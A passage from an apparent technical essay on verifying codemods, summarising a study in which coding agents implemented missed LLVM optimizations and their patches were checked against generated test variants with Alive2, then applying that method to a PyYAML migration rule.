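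Most codemods can't have such a proof. LLVM instructions state the type of every value, so a rule that removes `+ 0` can be limited to integers. In Python, the same pattern also matches floating-point numbers and NumPy arrays, for which the rule can be wrong. The YAML migration is meant to change behaviour, because `safe_load` should reject some files that `load` accepts. To prove that rule correct, someone would first have to define exactly which files the new program should still load.

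### From a correct rule to working code

Even in LLVM, somebody has to write a rule into the compiler, and the implementation may be narrower than intended or wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 19 such tasks to agents running on four models, three times each. The agents received the original problem report, usually with one example, and changed LLVM's C++ code.

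In one task, an expression shifts 4 right by x places and keeps only the last bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 only when x is 2, and the compiler can replace the expression with the test `x == 2`. The developer who originally fixed this covered both of LLVM's right-shift instructions and every power of two, as well as numbers such as 15 (1111 in binary), where the test becomes `x < 4`. One agent's version handled only one of the two shift instructions and left out numbers like 15.

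LLVM's existing tests were a poor guide to the quality of the patches. One agent's patch reduced the sum of eight identical one-bit numbers to 0, which is always the right answer. The result was faster than the developer's version, but the test failed because it checked for particular instructions. Another patch passed every test even though it sometimes added an unnecessary comparison.

The study therefore generated up to 1,000 variants of each task's test programs by replacing constants, swapping operators, changing types and adding further uses of a value. It then ran each patched compiler on the variants, checked the output with Alive2 and estimated its speed. A patch counted as valid if it never produced wrong code or slowed the program down.

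Between 47% and 68% of the patches were valid on every variant, depending on the model. Only 19% to 28% also matched the speed of the developer's version on every variant. The most common fault was an overly narrow rule, which affected 9 to 13 of the 19 tasks. Rules that produced wrong code were rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote none, while GPT-5.4 mini wrote them in seven tasks. All four models have successors, which would probably do better. The developers' patches never produced wrong code, although they slowed down some variants.

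Programmers can use the same method for codemods that nobody can prove correct. For the YAML rule, a model could start from a test that contains `yaml.load(f)` and write variants. One would add a `Loader` argument, another would import `load` directly, and a third would call `load` on an object from ruamel.yaml. The engine would apply the rule to each variant, and the test would run the result. The first variant would fail with a `TypeError`, the second would come back unchanged, and the rule would wrongly change the ruamel.yaml call in the third.

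A reviewer could read these three results in a minute or two, before looking at any of the 192 diffs. But the variants change only the code around the call, so none of them would reveal a configuration file with custom tags. Someone who knows PyYAML supports such tags would have to add a test file containing one.
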